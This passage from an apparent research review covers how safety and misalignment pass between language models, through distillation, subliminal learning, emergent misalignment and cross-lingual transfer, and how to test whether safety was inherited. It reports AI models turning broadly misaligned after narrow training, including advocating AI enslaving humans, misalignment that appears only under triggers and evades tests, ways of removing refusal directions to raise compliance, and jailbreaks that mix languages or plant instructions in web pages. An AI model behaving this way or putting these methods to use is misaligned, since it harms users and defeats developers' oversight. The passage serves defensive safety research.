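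Budathoki's team concludes that the student's template is the main cause of the damage, but the figures suggest that the damage comes mainly from the student and teacher both using the template. When both used it, Llama's rate on HarmBench was 39.8%, compared with 13.4% when only the student did and 11.4% when only the teacher did. Gemma showed the same pattern on SORRY-Bench, with rates of 51.4%, 18.3% and 16.9%. It is unclear why a mismatched teacher would protect Gemma, which did so badly without a teacher.

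Distilling with the template also rotated the harmfulness direction in the students' activations, so that its cosine similarity to the original fell to 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama. Without the template, the similarity was at least 0.97 in all three. Even so, Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench more than doubled after distillation without the template, although its direction was almost intact and harmful and harmless prompts stayed just as far apart along it. As with Swahili prompts in Qwen, the model could represent a prompt as harmful and still fail to refuse it.

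Budathoki and colleagues suggest leaving out the template during distillation and restoring it for users. This loses most of the improvement in following instructions, and it protects the student less when a user also leaves out the template, as anyone running an open-weight model can. On SORRY-Bench without the template, the attack success rate was 44.9% for the original Qwen and 57.7% for the student distilled without the template.

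### One teacher for refusals and another for the task

In both experiments, the student's training combined safety and usefulness in ways that let one undermine the other. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, separate them by using two teachers. Their method repairs a model that an attacker has fine-tuned on a mixture of useful and harmful examples, so that it has learned a skill and lost its refusals. The original aligned model acts as the teacher for harmful prompts, and the compromised model acts as the teacher for ordinary tasks:

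```
q = q(original model)      if the prompt is harmful
q = q(compromised model)   if the prompt is an ordinary task
ℓ = Σ q(v) log [ q(v) / p(v) ]  +  q̄ log ( q̄ / p̄ )
```

The sum covers only the K tokens to which the teacher assigns the highest probability, with K = 50 in the main recipe. The terms q̄ and p̄ are the total probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the remaining tokens. The student starts as a copy of the compromised model, so it already matches its task teacher and mainly has to change its behaviour on harmful prompts. Although the method's name includes "on-policy", the published loss is computed on a fixed set of examples, not on text that the student generates.

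The table shows results for models whose useful skill was writing SQL queries. The attacker, the repair and the test all used the models' standard chat template.

| Model | Attack success, original | After the attack | After the repair | SQL accuracy, after the attack | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.7% | 62.1% | 2.4% | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.3% | 61.6% | 7.9% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
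| Gemma 2 9B | 2.4% | 63.3% | 5.3% | 69.3% | 68.9% |

The repair restored nearly all of the original safety with no real loss of skill, and in Llama it took only 250 harmful prompts and 1,250 task examples. When the team removed the task teacher in a separate test, safety changed little but SQL accuracy fell from 60.7% to 56.3%, so the safety teacher seems to supply the safety and the task teacher the skill.

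The student also copied the weakness of its safety teacher, the original Llama. When the researchers replaced the chat template with a plain format, the repaired Llama answered 19.7% of harmful requests and the original answered 18.6%, so the repair had reproduced both the strengths and the weaknesses of the original model's safety almost exactly. If training only rewards agreement with the teacher, more data can't make the student safer than the teacher.

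This is the best case for inheriting safety by distillation, but its conditions were favourable. The teacher and student descend from the same model, and the developer has the aligned original for the student to learn from. The o1-mini experiment had neither advantage, and it relied on responses instead of probabilities. Guo and colleagues did not have to transfer refusals to a new language or a different model family, where a developer would most want to inherit them.

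### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

The opposite problem is a student that learns something nobody meant to teach. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. The main experiment, which Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, and others have since repeated in several forms, works as follows:

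1. **Give the teacher a trait.** A system prompt tells a model that it loves owls.
2. **Collect unrelated data.** The researchers ask this teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any response that contains anything else.
3. **Train a student.** They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers, without the system prompt.
4. **Ask about the trait.** The student now names the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before.

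Cloud's team found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, for a few animals, in Qwen2.5 7B. It also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, and when the teacher got its trait from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. Besides harmless traits such as a love of owls, students could acquire misaligned behaviour from data that contained none.

Two negative results shaped later explanations. The trait did not pass between models that started from different random weights. When the researchers shuffled the numbers across a teacher's responses, most of the effect disappeared, so the students were not simply learning which numbers owl-loving teachers produce most often.

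### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud's team offered a mathematical argument for why the effect should occur between copies of one model. Let both start with weights θ₀:

1. The teacher takes a small training step, Δ(T), that lowers some loss. For an owl-loving teacher, this might be a loss that is low when the model praises owls.
2. On an unrelated prompt, the outputs of teacher and student now differ by about J Δ(T), where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. Because the two models started out identical, the same J describes both.
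3. The student takes a step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs. Its size depends on the learning rate, ε.
4. The student's step cannot point away from the teacher's, because their dot product is a square.

```
Δ(S)        = ε Jᵀ J Δ(T)
Δ(S) · Δ(T) = ε ‖J Δ(T)‖² ≥ 0
```

For example, suppose a model has two weights, with Δ(T) = (3, 1), J = (1, −2) and ε = 0.1. The outputs differ by 3 − 2 = 1, so the student moves by (0.1, −0.2). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two steps is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so overall the student moves in the teacher's direction. Since the teacher's step lowered the loss for praising owls, the student's step lowers it slightly too, even though the student's training data contains nothing about owls.

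If the student and teacher started from different weights, their outputs would differ mostly for that reason, and J would no longer be the same for both models, so the argument's guarantee would not hold.

It also guarantees little about real training, which takes thousands of steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the result covers the student's first step, and that later steps may not stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines those later steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

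The teacher and student networks each had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, and the student then trained on images of random noise to match only the teacher's three extra outputs. Over 100 runs, the student classified real digits correctly 55% of the time on average, compared with about 10% for guessing, although it had never trained on a digit or a label.

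At 78% of the steps, matching the extra outputs also improved digit recognition. The two goals were almost unrelated at any one step, with an average cosine similarity below 0.01, but the small benefits added up. When the researchers removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in a tiny network. It also means that a student's training loss can look the same to developers whether or not the student is picking up the hidden ability.

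*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect in this kind of network to the layers that the digit outputs and the extra outputs share. The analysis also explains why adding extra outputs passes on more ability, and why noise works better than real images, which activate a narrower part of the network.

### What a student learns from the numbers

The mathematics explains why some transfer should occur, but not what changes inside a language model that starts to love owls. Blank's team proposes that the student learns a steering vector, a direction which changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The harmfulness direction is one example. They calculated one vector for the effect of the teacher's prompt and another for the effect of the student's training:

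```
v(teacher) = average of [ h(original, trait prompt) − h(original, neutral prompt) ]
v(student) = average of [ h(student, neutral prompt) − h(original, neutral prompt) ]
```

The teacher's and student's vectors became more similar as training went on. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer, even with the trait prompt still in place. Adding the vector without any prompt produced numbers that passed on the trait. In the trained student, undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the new preference.

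On this account, adding the vector makes the model favour owls and slightly changes which numbers it produces, for reasons specific to its weights. Filtering removes every mention of owls but leaves the pattern in the numbers. The easiest way for the student to reproduce that pattern is to learn the vector, which makes the student favour owls too. This would explain why some traits don't transfer. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs directly to Qwen did not change its stated preference, and none of the four preferences passed to a student.

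Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, emphasise the role of accidental connections in a model's weights. If the pattern in the numbers came from meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, random noise in the weights should weaken it. When they added noise to a model before using it as both teacher and student, transfer instead became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. Noise can evidently help carry a trait, but the result doesn't prove that accidental connections account for most of the transfer in a normal model.

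The two accounts largely agree that the numbers carry a pattern that means nothing outside the model, but they disagree about the student. Hadley and Gultepe found that students learned a steering vector only if the researchers had used one to give the teacher its trait. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference just as well without a matching vector.

This conflict may come partly from how the student was measured. Blank's team compared it with the change that the trait prompt caused, whereas Hadley and Gultepe compared it with a vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats". These directions may differ. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a single steering vector directly on the numbers from prompted teachers, and it failed to reproduce the preference. The steering-vector account is therefore well supported for Qwen2.5 7B, the source of most of its evidence, but doubtful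 as a general explanation.

The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual kind of adapter. The adapter's rank limits how many directions it can use to change each weight matrix. In Qwen2.5 7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Both faded at higher ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights.

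The system prompt mattered as much as the rank. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals when given the same system prompt as in training. With an empty system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. As in the distillation experiments with chat templates, a test in one format could miss what the student had learned in another.

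### When teacher and student are different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (October 2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that choosing a teacher from another model family is not enough to prevent subliminal learning. That precaution would work if subliminal learning needed a shared starting point. They compared small models, varying the starting weights, the training text or the order of that text one at a time. In the Pythia family, they had to train two of the models themselves, because the published models that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones.

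The table shows results for students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured a particular animal. A run counts as a transfer if the student favoured the animal more than any control student did. The last column shows how far the animal's probability rose in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
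| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer occurred in every condition, far more often than expected by chance. It therefore does not require a shared starting point, but a shared starting point makes it much stronger. The median rise was more than 40 times as large for identical Pythia models as for those with different weights and data order. The original argument still explains why transfer is strong between copies of a model, but it no longer supports the conclusion that transfer does not occur between unrelated models.

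Part of the answer may be that some of the signal is simpler than it seemed in the early experiments. The team built artificial lists that matched a teacher's lists only in how often each number appeared. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, compared with 5% to 36% for OLMo students. This frequency bias doesn't depend on details of one model's weights, so another model could plausibly learn from it too.

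Preferences transferred more readily when students trained on the teacher's token probabilities. The students wrote ordinary text, the team screened it for animal words, and the teacher supplied its probabilities at each position. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage. This transfer is easier to explain, because a teacher that prefers bears raises the probability of the word "bear" even where the student doesn't write it. When the team left animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained between two sizes of Pythia.

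Tang and colleagues also obtained subliminal learning in Pythia while training all the weights with the simplest standard optimiser. This contradicts Nief and colleagues' claim that the effect comes only from adapters, and Blank and colleagues' claim that it requires a more elaborate optimiser in language models. Both claims may still hold for the larger chat models those groups studied. The Pythia models had no chat training, had at most a few hundred million parameters in the number experiments, and often showed strong transfer only after training that made their ordinary writing worse.

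### What clean data leaves open

A developer may not be able to tell from reading the training data whether a student will inherit good values. Training on mostly safe responses from o1-mini made Gemma easier to attack, and training on lists of only numbers changed students' preferences. Cloud's team asked other language models to find the hidden trait in such data, and the models could not.

Removing borderline answers or animal names helped, but only because the researchers knew what to remove, which a developer worried about an unknown flaw in a teacher doesn't know.

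Testing the teacher only partly substitutes for testing the student. Tang's team trained teachers on documents that described bears as people's favourite animal, and varied where in the document the statement appeared. Teachers trained with the statement at the start preferred bears about as strongly as those trained with it at the end, but passed on much less of the preference. The direction of transfer also mattered. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

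The student also doesn't always acquire the teacher's exact trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), Zhao and Zhong gave each teacher a preference for one of 30 colours, cities or animals and measured how the student's preferences for all 30 changed. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of 900 comparisons, the student's preference rose more for another option, usually a related one, than for the teacher's. All of these teacher-student pairs started from the same model, so the pattern may differ between unrelated models.

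Far fewer experiments have tested whether a broad value such as honesty passes from teacher to student through unrelated data than whether a colour preference does. If values transfer the way colour preferences do, a teacher with one specific bad habit could produce a student with a different but related one, and a developer who tested the student only for the teacher's known faults would miss it.

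## What else shared representations carry

A student model can learn bad behaviors from its teacher as well as good ones, and an uncensored parent can make a merged model less safe. Shared representations may carry the same risk. If safety training in English affects a model's behavior in Swahili because both languages use the same parts of the model, harmful training in English could affect it in the same way.

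### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows from training on a narrow harmful task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an unexplained security flaw. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give violent or illegal advice in answer to ordinary questions, and to claim that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions 20% of the time, up from 0% before the training. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

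The same insecure code did not produce similar misbehaviour when the user in the training examples asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley's team therefore thinks the model generalises from the apparent intent behind the answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) adds that a model can learn only the narrow task, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient, so being harmful everywhere seems easier to learn than being harmful only in code.

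Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Most tests of inherited safety count refusals, so they could miss emergent misalignment.

The measured rates call for some caution. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that GPT-4o's 20% came from eight selected questions, while a broader set of 48 gave 6%. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways, and a model with a low overall rate can still have changed greatly in one kind of behaviour.

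### From English into seven other languages

Da Matta, Adesina and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether emergent misalignment crosses languages. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a family of multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English text, then tested the models in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yorùbá. Misalignment spread to all eight languages, but unevenly. Cohere, which makes the models, reports in its project summary *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) that the strength of transfer varied significantly between pairs of languages.

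The evidence for a shared mechanism comes from the models' activations, where the team found what appears to be a common misalignment direction. Transfer was stronger in languages whose representations overlapped more with this direction. Li's team had found a similar pattern for good behaviour, with English training reducing toxicity most in the languages the model represented most like English. With only eight languages, though, the link between overlap and transfer could partly reflect something else, such as how well the model handles each language.

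Oppong and colleagues found almost none of the English harm signal in Hausa prompts, yet misalignment learned in English reached Hausa in Tiny Aya. If both results held in one model, its Hausa users would get the harm from English training without the protection. But the results come from different models. Oppong's team studied versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen. Cohere built Tiny Aya to work in more than 70 languages, and another team found that most of its internal features are shared across languages. A fair comparison would require training copies of one model on safe and on harmful English text, then measuring how much of each effect reached Hausa.

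Training a model on harmless data can make it less safe. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers translated harmless data into various languages and used it to train adapters for models from three families. The models became significantly less safe, by amounts that depended on the language and the model. Some kept refusing harmful requests when both the training and the test were in English, but complied much more often when either was in another language. The models' general ability didn't reliably indicate their safety, because a model could stay useful in a language while becoming less safe in it.

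Da Matta and colleagues tested whether harmful training in English caused misbehaviour in other languages, while the second study tested for lost refusals, including losses that an English test would miss. Together, the studies suggest that languages share enough of a model's representations for damage to spread, but not enough for damage in English to predict damage in other languages.

Shared representations also carry opinions and cultural assumptions. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) concludes that languages depend on one another inside a model, so a developer can't treat alignment data for each language in isolation. Making representations more similar across languages can also remove differences that users want. In tests across six languages, methods that increase this similarity improved the transfer of facts but made models worse at giving answers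 suited to the user's culture.

### When later training resembles the safety data

Safety training and later fine-tuning can also interfere with each other when a model represents their data similarly. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) safety-trained Llama 2 themselves to control the safety data. For each later task, they ranked the safety examples by how closely their activations resembled those of the task's examples. They trained separate models on the 5,000 most similar safety examples, 5,000 random ones and the 5,000 least similar, then fine-tuned each model on the task.

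The table shows the share of unsafe responses to harmful prompts after that fine-tuning. Alpaca contains everyday instructions, SAMSum contains chat conversations to summarise, and the harmful pairs are 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The last column shows results for models trained on the full safety set of 7,774 prompts.

| Model | Later training | Most similar | Random | Least similar | Full set |
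|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Harmful pairs | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 64.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | Harmful pairs | 80.7% | 78.3% | 76.3% | 73.3% |

Safety usually held up better when the safety data was less like the later training data. The paper's headline figure of 10.33% is the difference in percentage points between 80.33% and 70.00% for the 13B model on SAMSum. Part of that gap probably existed before any later training. At that point, the 13B models given the most similar safety data averaged 16.7% unsafe responses, compared with 10.3% for those given the least similar.

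Hsiung and colleagues think similar examples activate the same pathways, so later training changes the weights that safety depends on. To check this, they fine-tuned 7B models, each safety-trained on 1,000 examples, on the harmful pairs. After five steps, the model with the most similar safety data gave unsafe responses 73.3% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the model with the least similar data. The difference fits their explanation but is small.

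The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. In every row of the table, models trained on the full set were safer than those trained on the 5,000 least similar examples, so discarding the similar ones would make a developer's model less safe. Adding safety examples during later training helped even more. When they made up 3% of the SAMSum data, the three 7B models trained on 5,000 safety examples gave unsafe responses 2.0% to 4.3% of the time.

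If the explanation is right, making Swahili activations more like English ones would also make later fine-tuning in English more likely to damage safety in Swahili. These experiments did not compare languages, however.

### How sharing changes the odds

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026) found that models with similar representations tend to share weaknesses. The same concern applies to domains within one model, where a shared mechanism can combine separate small risks into one large risk.

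Suppose a developer uses a model in ten domains, and an update has a 5% chance of breaking its safety in each. If the failures are independent, the chances are:

```
all ten fail:       0.05¹⁰      ≈ 1 in 10 trillion
at least one fails: 1 − 0.95¹⁰  ≈ 40%
```

If safety in all ten domains depends entirely on one mechanism with a 5% chance of breaking, there is a 5% chance that all ten fail together and a 95% chance that none fails.

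In a third case, between these two, the shared mechanism breaks 2% of the time, and each domain also has its own independent 3.06% chance of failing. The total risk in each domain is still 5%.

| Arrangement | At least one domain fails | All ten fail | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.5 |
| Partly shared | 28% | 1 in 50 | 0.5 |
| Fully shared | 5% | 1 in 20 | 0.5 |

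The average number of failures is the same with or without sharing. Sharing makes a failure in any domain less likely, but makes it far more likely that all domains fail at once. Simultaneous failure matters most when a developer plans to rely on the other domains while repairing a broken one, for example by translating Swahili requests into English.

Real models probably resemble the middle row, because both safety and misalignment transfer unevenly. Even in that row, nearly all the risk of total failure comes from the small shared part. Training safety separately in each domain wouldn't make the failures fully independent, because the domains would still share most of the model's weights. If the training data is translated from English, every language also inherits the same gaps.

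### One place to repair

Defenders of inheritance can reply that a shared mechanism gives developers one place to look for problems and fix them. For example, training the shared neurons in *Who Transfers Safety?* or the pathways that Miao and colleagues found makes a model safer in many languages. But disabling them makes the model easier to attack, so they are also a point of failure.

The best evidence that developers can block emergent misalignment at a shared point comes from Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5 14B. The model processed the same responses after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and again after one that described the speaker as careful. Nadaf used the differences in activations to find a few directions that represent this contrast. The directions for code, medicine, finance and sport overlapped far more than random ones would, and the model had them before any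 harmful training.

Removing these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the character directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

Removing the directions worked much better during training than afterward. When Nadaf removed them from a model that was already misaligned, its misalignment fell by only about a third, and three ways of editing its weights failed to eliminate it. Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful task. Users don't need that skill, but the result leaves open whether the method can separate a legitimate skill from the bad character that comes with it.

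Other results show that a developer could choose the right direction to change and still make a model worse. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that removing a similar direction from a misaligned Qwen2.5 32B model cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But pushing models away from the direction while training them on bad medical advice raised misaligned answers from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from 24% to 50% in a 7B model. Pushing along random directions caused no increase.

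Retraining on good examples is simpler, but early signs that it works quickly were misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and even protect it from further harmful training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths of the answers, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and harmful training could misalign the model again.

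A shared mechanism may be easier to monitor than to repair. Drake and Eberstadt measured how much their direction helped a model fit each of four harmful datasets. This measurement correctly ranked the datasets by how much misalignment they caused. The test is small, since a random ranking of four datasets would be right one time in 24.

Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code presented as educational. But a first step on ordinary chat moved it further still, so an alarm based on this measure would have flagged harmless data before insecure code.

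Monitoring can also miss misalignment that appears only in some contexts. After one of Nadaf's weight edits, the misaligned tendency returned when the prompt contained a trigger. In another experiment, a model trained on 5% insecure code and 95% harmless data gave aligned answers in standard tests but misaligned ones when its system prompt looked like Python code.

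## How to check that safety was inherited

A model may refuse harmful Swahili requests without having inherited its safety from English. Its training data may have included Swahili refusals, or it may refuse because it can't understand the requests. To show that safety was inherited, a developer has to know what the safety data contained and test the model in Swahili before and after the English safety training. Outsiders who test a commercial model usually can't do either, so they can find out whether it is safe in Swahili but not why.

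Each of the available tests establishes something different.

| Test | What a pass establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the target domain | The model responds safely to these prompts | It may refuse harmless prompts too, or misunderstand them all |
| Probe | The activations contain information about harm | The model may not use that information |
| Adding or removing a direction | The direction can change the response | The model may not respond that way unaided |
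| Held-out domains | Safety extends to domains the developer did not train or tune on | Those domains may closely resemble the training ones |
| Re-testing after later training | Safety survived that particular change | The next change may still damage it |

### Behaviour in the target domain

Only a behavioural test measures what users will experience, so the other tests can't replace it. It needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, to catch cases like Qwen2.5 7B in Yorùbá, which refused both at almost the same rate. Asking the model to explain what each request is for also helps identify refusals that come from misunderstanding.

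Counting refusals is harder in some languages than in others. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test by government institutes of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. Vij and colleagues report that responses in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid direct rejections, which would seem impolite. Some Cantonese responses steered the user towards a legal alternative without refusing. A count of explicit refusals would treat such responses as failures, so the annotators recorded separately whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

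To check that the same behaviour carried over from one language to another, a developer should compare responses prompt by prompt, not just compare totals. Two languages could each have ten failures in 100 prompts, all on different prompts. In the Cantonese part of the exercise, about as many prompts got an acceptable response only in English as only in Cantonese, and most of these mismatches reflected real differences in what the models wrote.

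English is also an unreliable standard, because a language that matches it may have inherited its weaknesses. On privacy, one model's share of acceptable responses was about 8 points lower in English than in the best other language, and the other model's was about 14 points lower.

### Probes and similar directions

When a behavioural test fails, a probe can help a developer choose a repair. A high AUC, meaning that the probe gives harmful and harmless prompts clearly different scores, suggests that the model has information it isn't using. But the probe may have learned a feature specific to one test set, so the developer should check that it also works on prompts from another source.

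Aziz and colleagues tried this with classifiers trained on activations from high-resource languages. They tested the classifiers on MultiJail and on IndoSafety, a benchmark for Indonesian languages. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts, where 0.5 is chance. The best classifier for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.933 on MultiJail and 0.902 on IndoSafety. One classifier for Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.653 and 0.560, which rose to 0.765 and 0.713 with a single calibration example. Good results in one model are therefore weak evidence about another.

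Comparing directions is even less informative, because similar geometry doesn't guarantee similar effects. In Ivanova's experiments on Qwen2.5 14B, the Belarusian refusal direction was closely aligned with the English one. But removing the English direction produced 81% of the largest possible increase in compliance with harmful Bashkir requests, while removing the Belarusian direction produced only 13%. Conversely, the Bashkir direction was almost at a right angle to the English one, yet removing it raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 43.9%.

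### Causal tests

The effect of adding or removing a direction depends on the layer where researchers intervene. When Aziz's team removed the direction they had pooled from ten high-resource languages, refusals in those languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen2.5 7B and below 15% in Gemma and Llama, but only at some of the middle layers. Removing it at other layers reduced refusals far less, so a researcher who tried only one layer could wrongly conclude that the direction had no effect.

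A causal test can also seem to succeed when the intervention hasn't weakened refusal. When Ivanova removed the Bashkir direction, the model's compliance with harmful Tajik requests fell from 92.0% to 84.6%, but the second figure alone would look like a collapse of refusal. In English, compliance went from 4.9% to 5.9%, which was no clear effect because the 95% confidence interval for the second figure (4.2% to 8.1%) included the starting rate. Researchers therefore need to report the starting rate and compare the result with that of removing a random direction.

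### Domains the developer left out

No developer can test every language, so a claim about the untested ones has to be based on results from languages left out of both the training data and smaller decisions, such as which layer to use or where to set a threshold.

Aziz's team calibrated a classifier with examples from one low-resource language and then tested it in others. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when a classifier flags every harmful prompt and no harmless ones. In Gemma, the average score was 0.912 in the calibration language and 0.908 in the others. It fell from 0.843 to 0.792 in Qwen and from 0.804 to 0.628 in Llama, so for Llama, success in one low-resource language would have predicted success in another poorly.

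The choice of languages matters as much as their number. Holding out Portuguese after training in Spanish is an easy test because the two languages are similar. Sentence retrieval, which predicted where toxicity training would transfer, might help a developer pick languages for testing that the model connects poorly to English.

A translated test may not be new to the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that most multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) If a model has trained on the English originals, a Swahili version partly tests its memory of them. The Forum also lists attacks that testing one language at a time would miss. An attacker can mix languages in one prompt,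 write a language in a different script, or hide foreign-language instructions in a web page that an agent will read.

### Testing again after every change

Later training can remove inherited safety without affecting refusals in English, as happened in some models trained on harmless multilingual data. Reading the new training data can't replace another test, because subliminal learning can pass on traits that aren't described in the data.

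A developer can get more from a repeated test by keeping the result for each prompt. Suppose a model gives 6 unsafe responses to 300 Swahili prompts before an update and 12 afterwards. Judged by the totals alone, an increase that large would occur by chance almost one time in ten. The individual results may be clearer:

```
6 prompts became unsafe, none became safe:   0.5⁶ = 1.6%
11 prompts became unsafe, 5 became safe:     10.5%
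```

These are the chances of a split at least that lopsided if the update had no real effect and each changed prompt was equally likely to change in either direction. In the first case, the update probably did damage. In the second, the model may just respond differently each time it runs the same prompt, and the developer should run each prompt several times to find out.

Test prompts also leak into training data over time. The Frontier Model Forum recommends protecting test sets and renewing them regularly. Replacing every prompt at once would make new results hard to compare with earlier ones, so a developer could keep a private core of prompts unchanged and renew the rest.

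### How many prompts a clean result needs

Suppose a model fails on a share p of harmful requests in some language. The chance that n random requests produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

If a model gives no unsafe responses to 300 test prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, 300 prompts would produce no failures only 4.9% of the time. For the 75 English prompts that Llama 3.1 8B handled without an unsafe response in Gaikwad's test, the limit is 3.9%.

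Testing 100 languages with 300 prompts each takes 30,000 prompts, and reaching the same limit for each of five harm types in each language takes 150,000. Even at a 1% failure rate, someone who sent 100 different harmful requests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answered.

Testing many languages also makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by chance. If the true failure rate were 1% in all 100 languages, about five of them would still show no failures in 300 prompts each. To keep the chance of even one false pass below 5%, a developer would need 757 prompts per language, or 75,700 in total.

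The arithmetic also assumes that the prompts are independent samples of what users might ask. Suppose the 300 prompts are 30 requests, each phrased in ten ways. If phrasing makes no difference to the model, the developer has run 30 tests, and the limit is 9.5%.

The joint exercise was large by current standards, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts. The table shows how much a clean result could have established for each harm type in a language with the full set of prompts.

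| Harm type | Prompts per language | Highest failure rate left open by no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 | 1.2% |
| Privacy | 148 | 2.0% |
| Intellectual property | 100 | 3.0% |
| Violent crime | 100 | 3.0% |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | 3.0% |

The true limits would be higher, because each set included some harmless prompts. On average, annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages were close to English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, with about half of responses acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one model. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on the same harm type.

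With 100 prompts and about 80% of responses acceptable, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 8 points, so small differences between languages on a single harm type could be due to chance. The analysis also covered only one run per language, though repeated trial runs in English and Japanese gave consistent results.

Nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests testing in tiers. Developers would test high-priority languages fully and a second group more lightly. For low-resource languages, they would set a minimum safety standard and do targeted research. This fits a limited budget, but the languages where inherited safety is weakest could get the least testing. The Forum partly addresses this by recommending that jailbreak tests cover more languages, because an attacker can choose any language, including one that few people use with the model.

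### When the judge misses failures

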